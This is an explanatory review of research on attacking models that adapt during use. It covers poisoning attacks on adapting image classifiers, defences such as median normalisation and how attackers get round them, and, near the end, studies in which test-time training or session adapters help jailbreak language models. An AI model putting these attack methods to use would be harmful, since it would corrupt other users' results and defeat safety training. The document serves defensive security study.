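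Standard evasion attacks, which are designed to make a model misclassify the attacker's own picture rather than to corrupt what it learns, don't transfer well to other users' pictures. AutoAttack, a strong collection of these attacks, raised the average error rate by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.6 points on ImageNet-C, each across four methods.

The strength of the attacks also depends on the attacker's share of the inputs. With 10% of the inputs instead of half, the high-entropy attack still raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 20.7% to 39.2%. At the same 10% share, the more damaging attack on EATA added about 4 points to the error rate, and the more damaging attack on SAR added about 1.

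### How much the surrogate recovers

Su and colleagues also prepared malicious inputs on each of three models: the released one, the surrogate and the service's current one. The table gives the resulting error rates on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR. Without an attack, the average is 18.9%.

| Model used to prepare inputs | Low-entropy, no penalty | Low-entropy, with penalty | High-entropy, no penalty | High-entropy, with penalty |
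|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.4% | 26.4% |
| Surrogate | 20.0% | 42.0% | 38.1% | 42.7% |
| Current | 23.5% | 45.5% | 37.8% | 42.5% |

With the penalty included, the surrogate was almost as useful as the current weights. Using the current weights instead added 3.5 points to the low-entropy attack and nothing to the high-entropy one. On CIFAR-100-C, the low-entropy attack gained 2.5 points and the high-entropy one again gained nothing.

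The released weights were much less useful. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacks with the penalty lost 16 to 18 points when the attacker used the released weights instead of the current ones. This may be partly because a successful attack moves the service's weights away from the released ones, which leaves an attacker who doesn't track the changes with an increasingly poor copy.

The low-entropy attack did almost nothing without the penalty. The penalty strengthened the high-entropy attack with the surrogate and the current model, but weakened it with the released model on CIFAR-10-C. The penalty made little difference to the high-entropy attack on TENT, where the surrogate version reached 72.8% without it and 73.9% with it.

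This is the study's cleanest evidence about access, because the model changes while the goal, data and inputs stay the same. But it measures only how much access to the weights helps the attacker. The attacker in the bottom row still can't see anyone else's pictures, so the small gap between the surrogate and the current model doesn't show that insider access as a whole helps little.

### An attacker who lacks only the labels

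*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* instead withholds the training data and the correct labels of the benign inputs from the attacker. The attacker still has the current weights, knows the adaptation method and can read the benign inputs. It tries to raise the error rate on the benign inputs in the same batch.

The idea behind this attack, the Feature Collapse Attack, is to divide the possible errors into two groups. The model may already be wrong about a picture, or it may be right but close enough to a boundary for a small change to alter its answer. If $F(x)$ is the model's label for picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\tilde x$ is a slightly altered picture, the total risk is

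$$R = \Pr[F(x)\neq y] \;+\; \Pr[F(x)=y \text{ and some } \tilde x \text{ gives } F(\tilde x)\neq F(x)]$$

The label-free paper rewrites the last term as the probability that a small change can alter the model's answer, multiplied by the probability that the answer is right. This suggests looking for pictures where a small change can alter the answer, and giving more weight to those the model probably gets right. An attacker can estimate how likely an answer is to be right from the model's confidence.

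The proof multiplies two averages as if they were independent, but predictions that are easy to change are often already wrong. The practical attack doesn't rely on this step, because it weights each picture by the model's confidence in its prediction.

The attack estimates the risk without labels by relying on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The last-layer features of each class gather tightly around a centre, the centres lie at equal distances from the overall average, and the network in effect gives each image the label of the nearest centre. An image whose features move away from the centre of its predicted class is therefore more likely to be misclassified. The attack's three loss terms follow from these properties. They move features away from their class centres, towards the overall average and away from their original positions.

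In each of the search's 100 rounds, the attacker runs the service's adaptation step on their own copy, compares the benign pictures' features before and after that step, and adjusts the malicious pixels to increase the loss. The attacker must therefore know the adaptation method, which the main version of the Distribution Invading Attack does not require.

With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack raised the error rates of all five methods tested by 17 to 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 11 to 13 on CIFAR-100-C and 6 to 8 on ImageNet-C. The methods were test-time batch normalisation, TENT, EATA, SAR and SoTTA. SAR and SoTTA both search for stable weights, and SoTTA also filters out uncertain inputs.

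The choice of network can affect the damage as much as the choice of attack. In the label-free paper, replacing the 50-layer ImageNet network with the smaller MobileNet-v2 raised the increase under test-time batch normalisation from 7 points to 17. The damage from the Distribution Invading Attack, which used correct labels, grew by a similar amount.

These results say nothing about an outsider, because the attack needs the real benign inputs.

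### Why the studies can't be compared directly

In the headline results on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate rose by about 17 points for Wu and colleagues' insider, 19 for the insider without labels and 18 for Su and colleagues' outsider. These similar figures don't show that insider access is worthless, because the attackers worked under very different conditions.

| | Wu and colleagues | Label-free paper | Su and colleagues |
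|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Current | Current | Surrogate |
| Benign inputs | Readable | Readable | Hidden |
| Correct labels of benign inputs | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Malicious share | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Largest pixel change, out of 255 | No limit | 8 | About 76 |
| Corruption severity | 3 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Network | 26 layers | 32 layers | 28 layers, wide |
| Malicious and benign inputs | Same batch | Same batch | Separate batches |
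| Increase in error | 17 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| Adaptation measured | Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation | Average of seven methods |

The most important difference is probably whether malicious and benign inputs share a batch. Su and colleagues put them in the same batch in their formal description, but place malicious batches between benign ones in their experiments. In the experiments, benign images therefore determine their own batch statistics, and the attacker can harm them only through lasting changes to the model. The Distribution Invading Attack works mainly by distorting the current batch's statistics, so separating the batches disables that mechanism, whatever the attacker can see.

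The restricted version of the attack had other disadvantages. Su and colleagues prepared its malicious inputs with the released model, while their own attacks used the updated surrogate. They also left half of the attacker's pictures unaltered as stand-ins for the benign inputs, so only about a quarter of all inputs were malicious, compared with half in the new attacks. When they gave the Distribution Invading Attack the surrogate and the feature penalty, TENT's error rate rose only from 26.0% to 27.0%. Outdated weights therefore explain little of the attack's weakness, which fits the view that its main mechanism no longer worked.

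Su and colleagues and the label-free paper both tested Cong and colleagues' entropy loss on CIFAR-10-C with TENT. The error rate without an attack was 19.7% in both. The outsider raised it to 33.8%, while the insider raised it only to 20.8%. The outsider did more damage, despite being unable to read other users' inputs, because it had a much larger share of the inputs and could change each pixel about ten times as much.

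Even with the same share of malicious inputs, neither attacker is consistently stronger. The table compares the increase in error, in percentage points, when 20% of the inputs were malicious. For the outsider, it uses whichever of Su and colleagues' two attacks did more damage.

| Adaptation method | Outsider, separate batches | Insider without labels, same batch |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 41.8 | 18.2 |
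| EATA | 10.5 | 17.1 |
| SAR | 2.4 | 17.6 |

The insider's results are nearly the same across the three methods because all of them recompute their statistics on the shared batch. The outsider's results vary with how each method updates its weights and which inputs it learns from. The effect of the outsider's attack on TENT also builds up over many batches.

An attacker can share a batch with other users without being able to read their inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger-based attacker also can't see other users' inputs, but works through shared batch statistics. So being an outsider doesn't imply that the attacker's inputs are batched separately.

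Iftee and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. Their appendix defines a white-box attacker as having both the current weights and other users' inputs, and a grey-box attacker as having neither. The rest of the set-up is the same, and overall accuracy under the two attacks mostly differed by less than one point. But the discussion of the results mentions only access to the weights, so it isn't clear whether or how the white-box attacks used other users' inputs. If they did, both kinds of access changed at once.

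Inputs on the benign devices also never share a batch with malicious ones, which appear only on the attackers' own devices. With the Distribution Invading Attack's loss on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on the benign devices was 81.2% with no attack, 81.1% when the attackers had full access, and 81.0% when they didn't. The attack did almost no damage there even with full access, so removing that access couldn't weaken it much. Accuracy was lower on the unaltered half of the attackers' own inputs, which did share batches with malicious ones, at 76.1% with full access and 75.5% without it. But the attackers can see those inputs either way, so this result doesn't measure the value of reading other users' inputs.

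### An experiment that would isolate read access

To measure the value of reading the batch, an experimenter could give two attackers the same current weights, loss, share of the batch and pixel limit. Both would attack the same batches, with the same network and the same corruptions, and their malicious inputs would share a batch with the benign ones. The only difference would be what each attacker uses during the search:

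1. The insider searches for malicious inputs using the actual benign pictures.
2. The outsider searches using many sets of similar pictures, and looks for malicious inputs that work well on average.
3. The experimenter adds each attacker's inputs to the same benign pictures, runs the adaptation separately for each, and compares the results.

Wu and colleagues suggest the outsider's approach in an earlier version of their paper, with online images as possible substitutes for the benign ones. Averaging over many sets of substitutes matters because inputs that fit only one set may fail on the real batch. The outsider would need more computing time for each step, so the experimenter should let both searches run until they stop improving. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake the effect of a weak search for the effect of lacking access.

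The comparison should also account for which labels each attacker knows, since an outsider knows the labels of their own stand-ins but an insider may not know the labels of the benign inputs. Giving both attackers a loss that needs no labels, such as the one in the label-free paper, would remove this difference.

Repeating the test with the surrogate and with the released weights would show whether read access matters more when the attacker knows less about the model. Putting malicious and benign inputs in separate batches would show how much of the value of read access comes from the shared statistics. Existing experiments are large enough to detect small effects, since with 750 batches of 160 benign pictures, the average error rate would vary by chance by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

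Reading the batch may help an indiscriminate attack only slightly. The average of a feature over 160 pictures varies much less from batch to batch than the feature does from picture to picture, so an outsider with good stand-ins can predict the batch statistics fairly well. Reading the batch should help more when batches are small, or when the outsider doesn't know which corruption other users' pictures have.

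Evaluating a targeted attack requires a third type of attacker, who has a copy of the target picture but can't see the rest of the batch. An attacker who has neither the target picture nor a trigger to mark it has little basis for choosing malicious inputs that push that picture towards a particular label. An attacker could have a copy if the victim submits a photograph that is already public. Comparing this attacker with the full insider would show how much seeing the other users' pictures helps the attack.

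## Which defences hold against which attacker?

In tests by Park and colleagues, MedBN, a defence that uses a median instead of an average inside the network, cut a targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 84% to 19%. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger-based attack still succeeded about 78% of the time against MedBN. Park and colleagues' attacker supplied a fifth of each batch, while Nguyen and Nguyen's supplied half and prepared the malicious inputs on a different version of the model. A defence result is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

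Whether a defence holds also depends on how the attack reaches other users. Some attacks distort the statistics of a shared batch and others make lasting changes to the model's weights, and most defences address only one of these.

### Mixing in the training statistics

An attacker can't alter the means and variances that the developer stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore mix these stored values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with the values from the current batch, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$:

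$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary test-time batch normalisation, and setting $\tau = 1$ freezes the statistics. The defence multiplies each malicious picture's effect on the mean by $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.6$, 20 malicious pictures shift a single layer's mean about as much as 8 would without the defence.

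Wu and colleagues chose 0.6 because accuracy on ImageNet-C fell only above that value. But eight malicious pictures are enough for most targeted attacks on ImageNet-C, so mixing alone should help an ordinary network only slightly. Because the attack disturbs later layers most, they also used only the training statistics in the last few normalisation layers. With 20 malicious pictures in a batch of 200, doing this in the last eight layers lowered the attack's success rate on an ordinary network by about 40%. Both measures together lowered it by about 50%, with little loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that an attacker who submits more pictures may still succeed. They don't say in the main text whether the attacker took the mixed statistics into account when searching for malicious pictures.

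Park and colleagues retested this defence against an attacker who knows about it. They also tested a running average that gives earlier statistics 80% of the weight and the current batch 20%. The table compares both with ordinary test-time batch normalisation and with MedBN. The attacker supplied 40 of 200 pictures on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 of 200 on ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Mixed statistics | Running average | MedBN |
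|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, targeted success | 83.9% | 33.9% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, targeted success | 91.8% | 16.6% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C, targeted success | 97.8% | 32.2% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, error under indiscriminate attack | 31.0% | 28.0% | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error under indiscriminate attack | 59.8% | 55.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-C, error under indiscriminate attack | 81.5% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 69.7% |

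The running average's result on CIFAR-10-C is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If the current batch counts for a fifth of the average, 40 malicious pictures have roughly the effect of 8. With 40 malicious pictures, the attack succeeded in 18% of trials against the running average, compared with 22% for ten malicious pictures and no defence. In these tests, the attacker targeted one batch after a series of benign ones, so the earlier statistics were clean. When the attacker put malicious pictures in every batch, the error rate was 28.8% with the running average, below the 35.3% without a defence.

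Mixed statistics protected well against targeted attacks but poorly against indiscriminate ones. On a wide 28-layer network, an indiscriminate attack caused a higher error rate with mixed statistics (43.0%) than with no defence (37.3%). The training statistics probably work poorly for that network on heavily corrupted pictures, since a frozen network of the same type misclassified 43.8% of such pictures in Su and colleagues' tests.

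### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN normalises each channel with the median $\eta$, the middle value when all the values $z$ in the channel are sorted. It measures the spread around that median:

$$\eta = \text{median}\{z\}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum (z-\eta)^2$$

Suppose four users send the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and an attacker sends 1,000. The mean jumps from 3 to 202.4, but the median only moves from 3 to 4. Using the median therefore limits the damage, but doesn't always prevent it. If a model classifies numbers above the median as high and the rest as low, 5 is still classified as high after the attack, but 4 changes from high to low.

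How far an attacker can move the batch median depends on how much of the batch they supply. If an attacker supplies 40 of 200 pictures and makes all their values in a channel as high as possible, the median moves to about the 62nd percentile of the benign values. With 80 malicious pictures, it moves to about the 83rd. Once the attacker supplies half the batch, the median can move outside the benign range. Park and colleagues prove more generally that one malicious value can move a mean any distance, but a minority of malicious values can move a median only a limited distance.

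Park and colleagues' proof covers only the centre. The spread $\rho^2$ is still an average, so a single extreme value can inflate it and shrink the differences between benign pictures. They also tried a median for the spread, which protected the model well but made it substantially less accurate, so they kept the average.

Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate only slightly on the CIFAR benchmarks, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The increase on ImageNet-C was larger, from 66.6% to 69.6%, but the indiscriminate attack then added almost nothing to the error rate.

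MedBN protected less well as the attacker's share of the batch grew. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack succeeded in 7% of trials with 10 malicious pictures in a batch of 200, 19% with 40 and 38% with 80, compared with 22%, 84% and 99% without a defence. MedBN's protection was also weaker in small batches. With about a fifth of the pictures malicious, the attack's success rate rose from 19% in batches of 200 to 29% in batches of 16.

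### Training on altered pictures

In adversarial training, the developer alters training pictures to make the model fail, then trains the model to label them correctly. Wu and colleagues expected this to help because the altered pictures also shift the batch statistics, so the model learns to tolerate such shifts. They tested two publicly available 50-layer ImageNet networks trained this way.

When 8 of the 200 pictures in a batch were malicious, the targeted attack's success rate was about 80% lower on the defended networks than on an ordinary network, but with 32 malicious pictures it exceeded 70%. Recomputing the batch statistics still improved the defended networks' accuracy on corrupted pictures, so operators could keep the benefit of adapting.

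Wu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests with test-time batch normalisation alone. Their usual attack ignores the gradient step, so they warn that using this attack against methods that also update weights could make a defence look stronger than it is.

Cong and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence against damage to the weights. They trained a TTT model on malicious pictures made with their own method, then sent it 100 more. The new pictures didn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the training itself had lowered it, and each training pass took about 13 times as long. They say in their introduction that none of their four defences worked, which is too pessimistic about this one. However, they tested the model against the same attack they had trained it on, with an attacker who didn't change tactics in response.

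Cong and colleagues also tried three ways to clean up incoming pictures, hoping to destroy the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes:

- **Fewer brightness levels.** They cut each colour value from 8 bits to 4 or 2.
- **Random resizing and padding.** They enlarged each 32-pixel picture to a random size of up to 40 pixels and added a black border.
- **JPEG compression.** They compressed pictures at quality settings of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100.

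None of these three measures stopped the damage. The service can't tell which pictures are malicious, so it has to apply the same measures to benign ones, and accuracy fell as the compression became stronger. It is unsurprising that random resizing failed, because the attacker had already resized pictures at random while searching for malicious changes. The other two measures also failed, even though the attacker had not prepared for them in this way.

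### Filtering inputs and slowing updates

Su and colleagues looked for ways to protect the weights by adding features of sturdier adaptation methods to simple entropy minimisation:

- **An entropy threshold.** The model learns only from predictions whose entropy is below $0.05\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the model must be roughly 98% confident.
- **Augmentation.** The model also trains on altered copies of each picture, which may disrupt an attacker's precise pixel changes.
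- **A moving average.** A second copy of the model keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each update and guides the first.
- **Random resets.** Each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

The table shows error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half the inputs were malicious. Without an attack, TENT's error rate was 19.7%, and a frozen model's was 43.8%.

| Protection | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
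|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and moving average | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random resets only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

As expected, the threshold helped much more against high-entropy inputs than against low-entropy ones. Under low-entropy attack, the model with the threshold still did worse than a frozen one. Adding augmentation greatly reduced the damage from both attacks. The moving average then removed most of the remaining damage, though its effect might have looked larger if Su and colleagues had added it earlier. They don't report error rates without an attack for the separate combinations, so how much each one reduces accuracy is unknown.

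These results apply only when malicious and benign inputs arrive in separate batches. In a shared batch, filtering leaves the batch statistics exposed.

Filters also miss many malicious inputs. Park and colleagues found that the Distribution Invading Attack's pictures tend to produce confident predictions. Malicious pictures made up 20% of a batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The targeted attack succeeded in 75% of CIFAR-10-C trials against ETA and 77% against SAR, both of which filter by entropy. SAR also protects against large, noisy updates, but the malicious pictures produced small gradients, so this protection had little effect on them.

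Augmentation can help an attacker. It strengthened Hoang and colleagues' attack on a simple adaptation method, so an operator who adds augmentation because of Su and colleagues' results could become more vulnerable to that attack. CoTTA, which combines augmentation with a moving average and random resets, resisted both kinds of attack fairly well.

### The same defences against a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen tested several of these defences against their trigger-based attack on CIFAR-10-C. MedBN lowered the attack's average success rate across two triggers and five adaptation methods from 88% to 78%, a much smaller drop than in Park and colleagues' tests.

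They attribute MedBN's apparent strength mainly to gradient masking, in which a defence hides information the attacker needs without removing the weakness. A small change to a value normally doesn't affect the median unless that value is the median, so an attacker who searches for malicious pixels on a MedBN model gets little guidance about which way to change them. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker instead searches on the originally released model, which uses ordinary averages, and the resulting pictures also work against MedBN.

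This may partly explain the difference between the two studies, but the attacker's share of the batch is another plausible cause. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied exactly half the batch, just outside the range that Park and colleagues' proof covers. A further 5% of the pictures carried the trigger. When Park and colleagues tested different shares, they used at most 80 malicious pictures in 200, or 40%. Running the trigger-based attack against MedBN with 20% malicious pictures would help separate the two explanations.

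CoTTA did better at first. The attack succeeded in only about 13% of cases, compared with about 3% without an attack. The attackers then raised the success rate to about 41% by applying ordinary alterations, such as blurring, cropping and flipping, to their malicious pictures, without having to optimise the attack against CoTTA.

Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the recovery to the moving average. They argue that brittle changes average out over time, while changes that survive alteration push the model in a consistent direction and accumulate. But CoTTA also uses augmentation, and the experiment doesn't isolate the moving average, so the altered pictures may have worked because they prepared the attack for CoTTA's own alterations.

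Entropy filters failed here too, because the malicious pictures had lower entropy than benign ones. The attack succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases against EATA and 93% to 96% against SAR. A method designed to remove triggers from pictures worked better than MedBN, lowering the average success rate for the patch trigger from 84% to 56%. This method would offer no obvious protection against the Distribution Invading Attack, which needs no trigger.

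### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers in a neighbouring field used adaptation as a defence against evasion, hoping that a model that adjusts to its test inputs would be harder to fool than a fixed one. Such methods are called transductive. Two later papers re-examined these defences: *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce and colleagues, 2022). According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the findings, the defences made models only slightly more robust.

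An attack designed for a fixed model can fail against an adapting one because the model has changed by the time the input arrives. Researchers may then wrongly credit the defence. A fair test lets the attacker account for the defence when searching for an input, or use another method if the defence makes that search difficult.

Chen and colleagues designed their attacks to make the model misclassify the attacker's own inputs, but Su and colleagues tried two of them as ways to harm other users. Across four adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, the two attacks raised the average error rate from 18.3% to 24.3% and 24.8%. They did less damage than Su and colleagues' own attacks, but more than AutoAttack, which doesn't account for adaptation.

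Park and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to get around MedBN by adding a penalty that keeps the median of the malicious inputs close to the median of the benign ones. The penalty weakened the attack because it penalises changes to the statistic that the attack needs to change. The attack's success rate against TENT fell from 18.4% to 7.5% with MedBN and from 72.4% to 31.9% without it.

An attacker who knows about a defence can still run the ordinary attack, so an adapted attack that does worse than the ordinary one is little extra evidence for the defence. A stronger test would prepare the Distribution Invading Attack on a model with ordinary averages and then use it against MedBN, as Nguyen and Nguyen did with their own attack. Another would target the spread, where a few extreme values still have unlimited influence.

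Su and colleagues' best combination uses augmentation and a moving average. They didn't test it against an attacker who prepares inputs to survive alteration, a change that partly defeated CoTTA. The near-normal error rates in their table are for the two attacks they ran, and error rates could be higher against this attacker.

### Removing what the attack depends on

An operator can take away something the attacker needs, rather than make adaptation harder to mislead. The strictest option is to adapt the model to each input alone and then reset it, as MEMO does. This removes the risk whatever the attacker knows, but usually lowers accuracy.

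A less drastic option is to adapt separately for each user, giving each their own batches and their own copy of whatever the model updates. For TENT, each copy would hold less than 1% of the model's parameters. An attacker with an ordinary account could then harm only their own results. The risk would remain for users who process other people's pictures, such as a moderator whose batch contains strangers' uploads.

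The main drawback is having fewer pictures to learn from. A user who sends ten pictures a day would take 20 days to fill a batch of 200, so the service would have to use small batches. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that small batches can work. With eight pictures at a time and some weight on the training statistics, accuracy was about two points lower than with all the pictures. There appears to be no published test of per-user adaptation on a shared service. The nearest evidence comes from Iftee and colleagues' federated experiments, where benign devices lost almost no accuracy when each device adapted alone.

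Resetting the weights after every batch protects only users in later batches. It also makes TENT equivalent to plain test-time batch normalisation, because the reset discards each update before the model uses it. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, this would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity by about three percentage points. Resets also mean that an attacker who has the released weights doesn't need to track the current ones.

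Operators can also assign inputs to batches at random and restrict who can read inputs before processing. Wu and colleagues tested both defences against a targeted attack, using ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise. An attacker who couldn't read the other inputs used training pictures with similar noise as stand-ins. With random batching, the attacker spread identical malicious pictures throughout the test set, so the number in the victim's batch varied around the stated average. The last three columns show the attack's success rates against three adaptation methods.

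| Malicious inputs in 200 | Can read the batch? | Random batching? | Batch normalisation | TENT | Hard pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | No | 92% | 92% | 72% |
| 5 | No | No | 64% | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | No | Yes | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| 10 | Yes | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | No | No | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| 10 | No | Yes | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Each rate comes from about 25 trials, so a difference of 4 or 8 points is only one or two trials. Reading the batch made a larger difference, 28 to 40 points, when the attacker submitted five malicious pictures. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of read access, which depends on how many inputs the attacker can submit. With ten malicious pictures, an attacker who couldn't read the batch still succeeded in at least 84% of trials. That attacker apparently still had the current weights and a copy of the target picture,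 so the results don't show how well an ordinary customer would do.

Random batching hardly changed the success rates, but it forces the attacker to send many more inputs. If the service draws its batches from 20,000 waiting inputs, the attacker must send about 1,000 malicious inputs, instead of 10, to make up 5% of a batch. Holding inputs back to create a larger pool also delays everyone's answers, and Wu and colleagues don't measure that delay.

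Restricting read access does not reduce accuracy, and it also protects users' privacy. It offers no protection against the attacks by Su and colleagues or Nguyen and Nguyen, which never use other people's inputs. Against those attacks, an operator could limit the share of a batch that any one account may fill, which would also help keep the attacker below the half of the batch needed to defeat a median. An attacker with many accounts could get around this limit, and apparently no published work has tested how well it would work.

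## Do the same threat models fit language models that learn while in use?

The same kind of threat model applies to language models that learn while in use, but the victim is often different. Attackers of adapting image classifiers try to change the answers other people get. In several attacks on adapting language models, the attacker instead tries to get an answer that the model's safety training should make it refuse to give, which security researchers call a jailbreak. If the model's changes stay within the attacker's own session, other users' answers stay the same, and any harm comes from what the attacker does with the answer.

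Sharing a batch with an attacker also matters less for language models. Providers process many people's requests together, but the models generally normalise the values for each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so an attacker has no batch mean to shift. To affect another user, an attacker has to change something that the service keeps.

### What changes, and for whom

The table lists the main ways in which a deployed language model can adapt. The last column largely determines which attacks make sense.

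| What changes | How long the change lasts | Who can influence it | Whose answers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, reset after each answer | One answer | The person asking, and anyone who supplies text the model trains on | The person asking |
| A small adapter, kept for a session | Until the session ends | The user in that session | The same user |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions | As long as the operator keeps the new weights | Anyone whose questions enter the test data | Everyone who uses the new weights |
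| Weights, through training on users' feedback | Until the operator replaces the model | Anyone who rates answers | Everyone who uses the model |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the entry | Anyone whose conversations the service stores | Anyone whose request retrieves the entry |

### Weights that reset after each answer

In test-time training, a service takes a few gradient steps on text related to a request, answers with the changed weights, and then restores the original ones. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes that a provider offers this to customers, and compares three attackers who control different parts of the training text. The first controls only the request, which the model trains on. The second supplies a few examples of requests and partial answers. The third supplies a short target text for the request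 itself.

Researchers tested seven models on 50 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. They updated the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Without this training, the average success rate was 4%. It rose to 17% when the model trained on the request, 95% when it trained on the attacker's examples, and 93% when it trained on the target text.

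The 17% figure is notable because these requests contained no special attack text. But the effect varied by model and number of training steps. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely changed. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 16% after one training step and 2% after five. An attacker who can't choose the number of steps could therefore succeed much less often than average.

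The other two attackers need more than chat access because they choose the answers the model learns from. Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated service for test-time training, so they used Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers train models and choose settings such as the learning rate. After ten training steps on a 120-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded for 100% of requests when the model trained on examples and 98% when it trained on target text. Training on the request alone never worked in this test.

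Brief training can also damage a model so that it repeats the target text or produces gibberish. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs, and the language model they used as a judge classified every one as harmful. Adding them to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled answers cut the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. The reported success rates exclude outputs that fail a separate validity check, so the judge's error shouldn't account for those rates.

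Resetting the weights protects later users, as it does with image classifiers, but it doesn't stop this kind of attacker, who already has the answer before the reset.

### An adapter that lasts for a session

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that keeps learning throughout a session. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access, which means sending queries and reading the replies. The attacker knows that the service adapts, but not how, and can't see the weights or settings or supply answers for the model to learn from. This is a black-box attacker in the terms used for image classifiers.

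The service answers each query first and then learns from it, as TENT does with a batch of pictures. If $\theta$ is the fixed model, $\phi_t$ the adapter after turn $t$, $C_t$ the conversation so far and $q_t$ the new query, then the reply $r_t$ and the update are

$$r_t \sim p_{\theta,\phi_{t-1}}(\cdot \mid C_t, q_t), \qquad \phi_t = U(\phi_{t-1}, q_t)$$

The update $U$ makes the model better at predicting the text of the query. It gives more weight to text that the model predicts badly, so it does roughly the opposite of EATA, which skips uncertain inputs. The service discards the adapter when the session ends.

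Each attack consisted of 11 prepared queries followed by a harmful request, and the model learned only from the 11 queries. Feng and colleagues also sent the same queries to a frozen copy of the model to separate the effect of learning from that of a long conversation. They tested 100 harmful requests on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often another language model judged the final answer harmful. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while best of ten counts an attack as successful if any of ten sampled answers is harmful.

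| Model | Greedy, frozen | Greedy, updating | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updating raised the success rate by 13.00 percentage points with greedy decoding and by 22.25 points with best of ten. The frozen models complied with about a third of the requests under greedy decoding, so the conversation alone accounted for much of the attack's success.

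Feng and colleagues then tested whether the rise depended on the text the model learned from. The model still received and answered the attack queries, but after each reply it learned from a different text. These averages over the four models are based on the researchers' results for each model.

| What the model learned from | Greedy | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | 34.3% | 43.8% |
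| The attack queries | 47.3% | 66.0% |
| Harmless text on the same topic | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Harmful text on another topic | 34.5% | 48.3% |
| Harmless text on another topic | 31.8% | 43.5% |

Updating in itself therefore doesn't explain the rise, and neither does learning from harmful text of any kind. The text had to be both harmful and related to the final request. A first-order approximation suggests why. For a possible answer $y$ to the last query, with the conversation held fixed, the change in its log-probability is roughly

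$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\langle \phi_t-\phi_{t-1},\; \nabla_{\phi}\log p_{\phi_0}(y\mid C_T,q_T)\big\rangle$$

Each update helps the attacker to the extent that it makes $y$ more likely. Learning to predict a closely related question tends to do this, while learning from unrelated text should have little effect.

Updates can also act indirectly, by changing the model's earlier replies, which then become part of the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated the direct and indirect effects in Qwen3-8B by pairing each conversation with each version of the adapter. Using only the adapted weights raised best-of-ten success from 67% to 71%. Using only the conversation from the updating session raised it to 80%, and using both raised it to 85%. But with greedy decoding, the adapted weights had the larger effect, raising success from 59% to 66% on their own, while the conversation alone raised it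 to 60%.

The adapter's effect was also narrow. With no conversation history, the adapted model complied with the final request from the session it was adapted in 8% of the time, but with final requests from other sessions only 2.1% of the time. The unadapted model complied 1% of the time. Even an attacker who could pass the adapter to another user would have gained little general control over the answers that user received.

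Learning during use doesn't always let an attacker achieve more than they could against a frozen model. Feng and colleagues tested an existing attack that works by analogy and keeps harmful content out of the earlier queries. Updating the weights didn't consistently help this attack. With frozen weights, it succeeded in 35% of greedy trials on Llama and 40% on Gemma, which are higher rates than the poisoning attack achieved with updating turned on. On the two Qwen models, however, the poisoning attack was much stronger.

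### Checking the text or checking the weights

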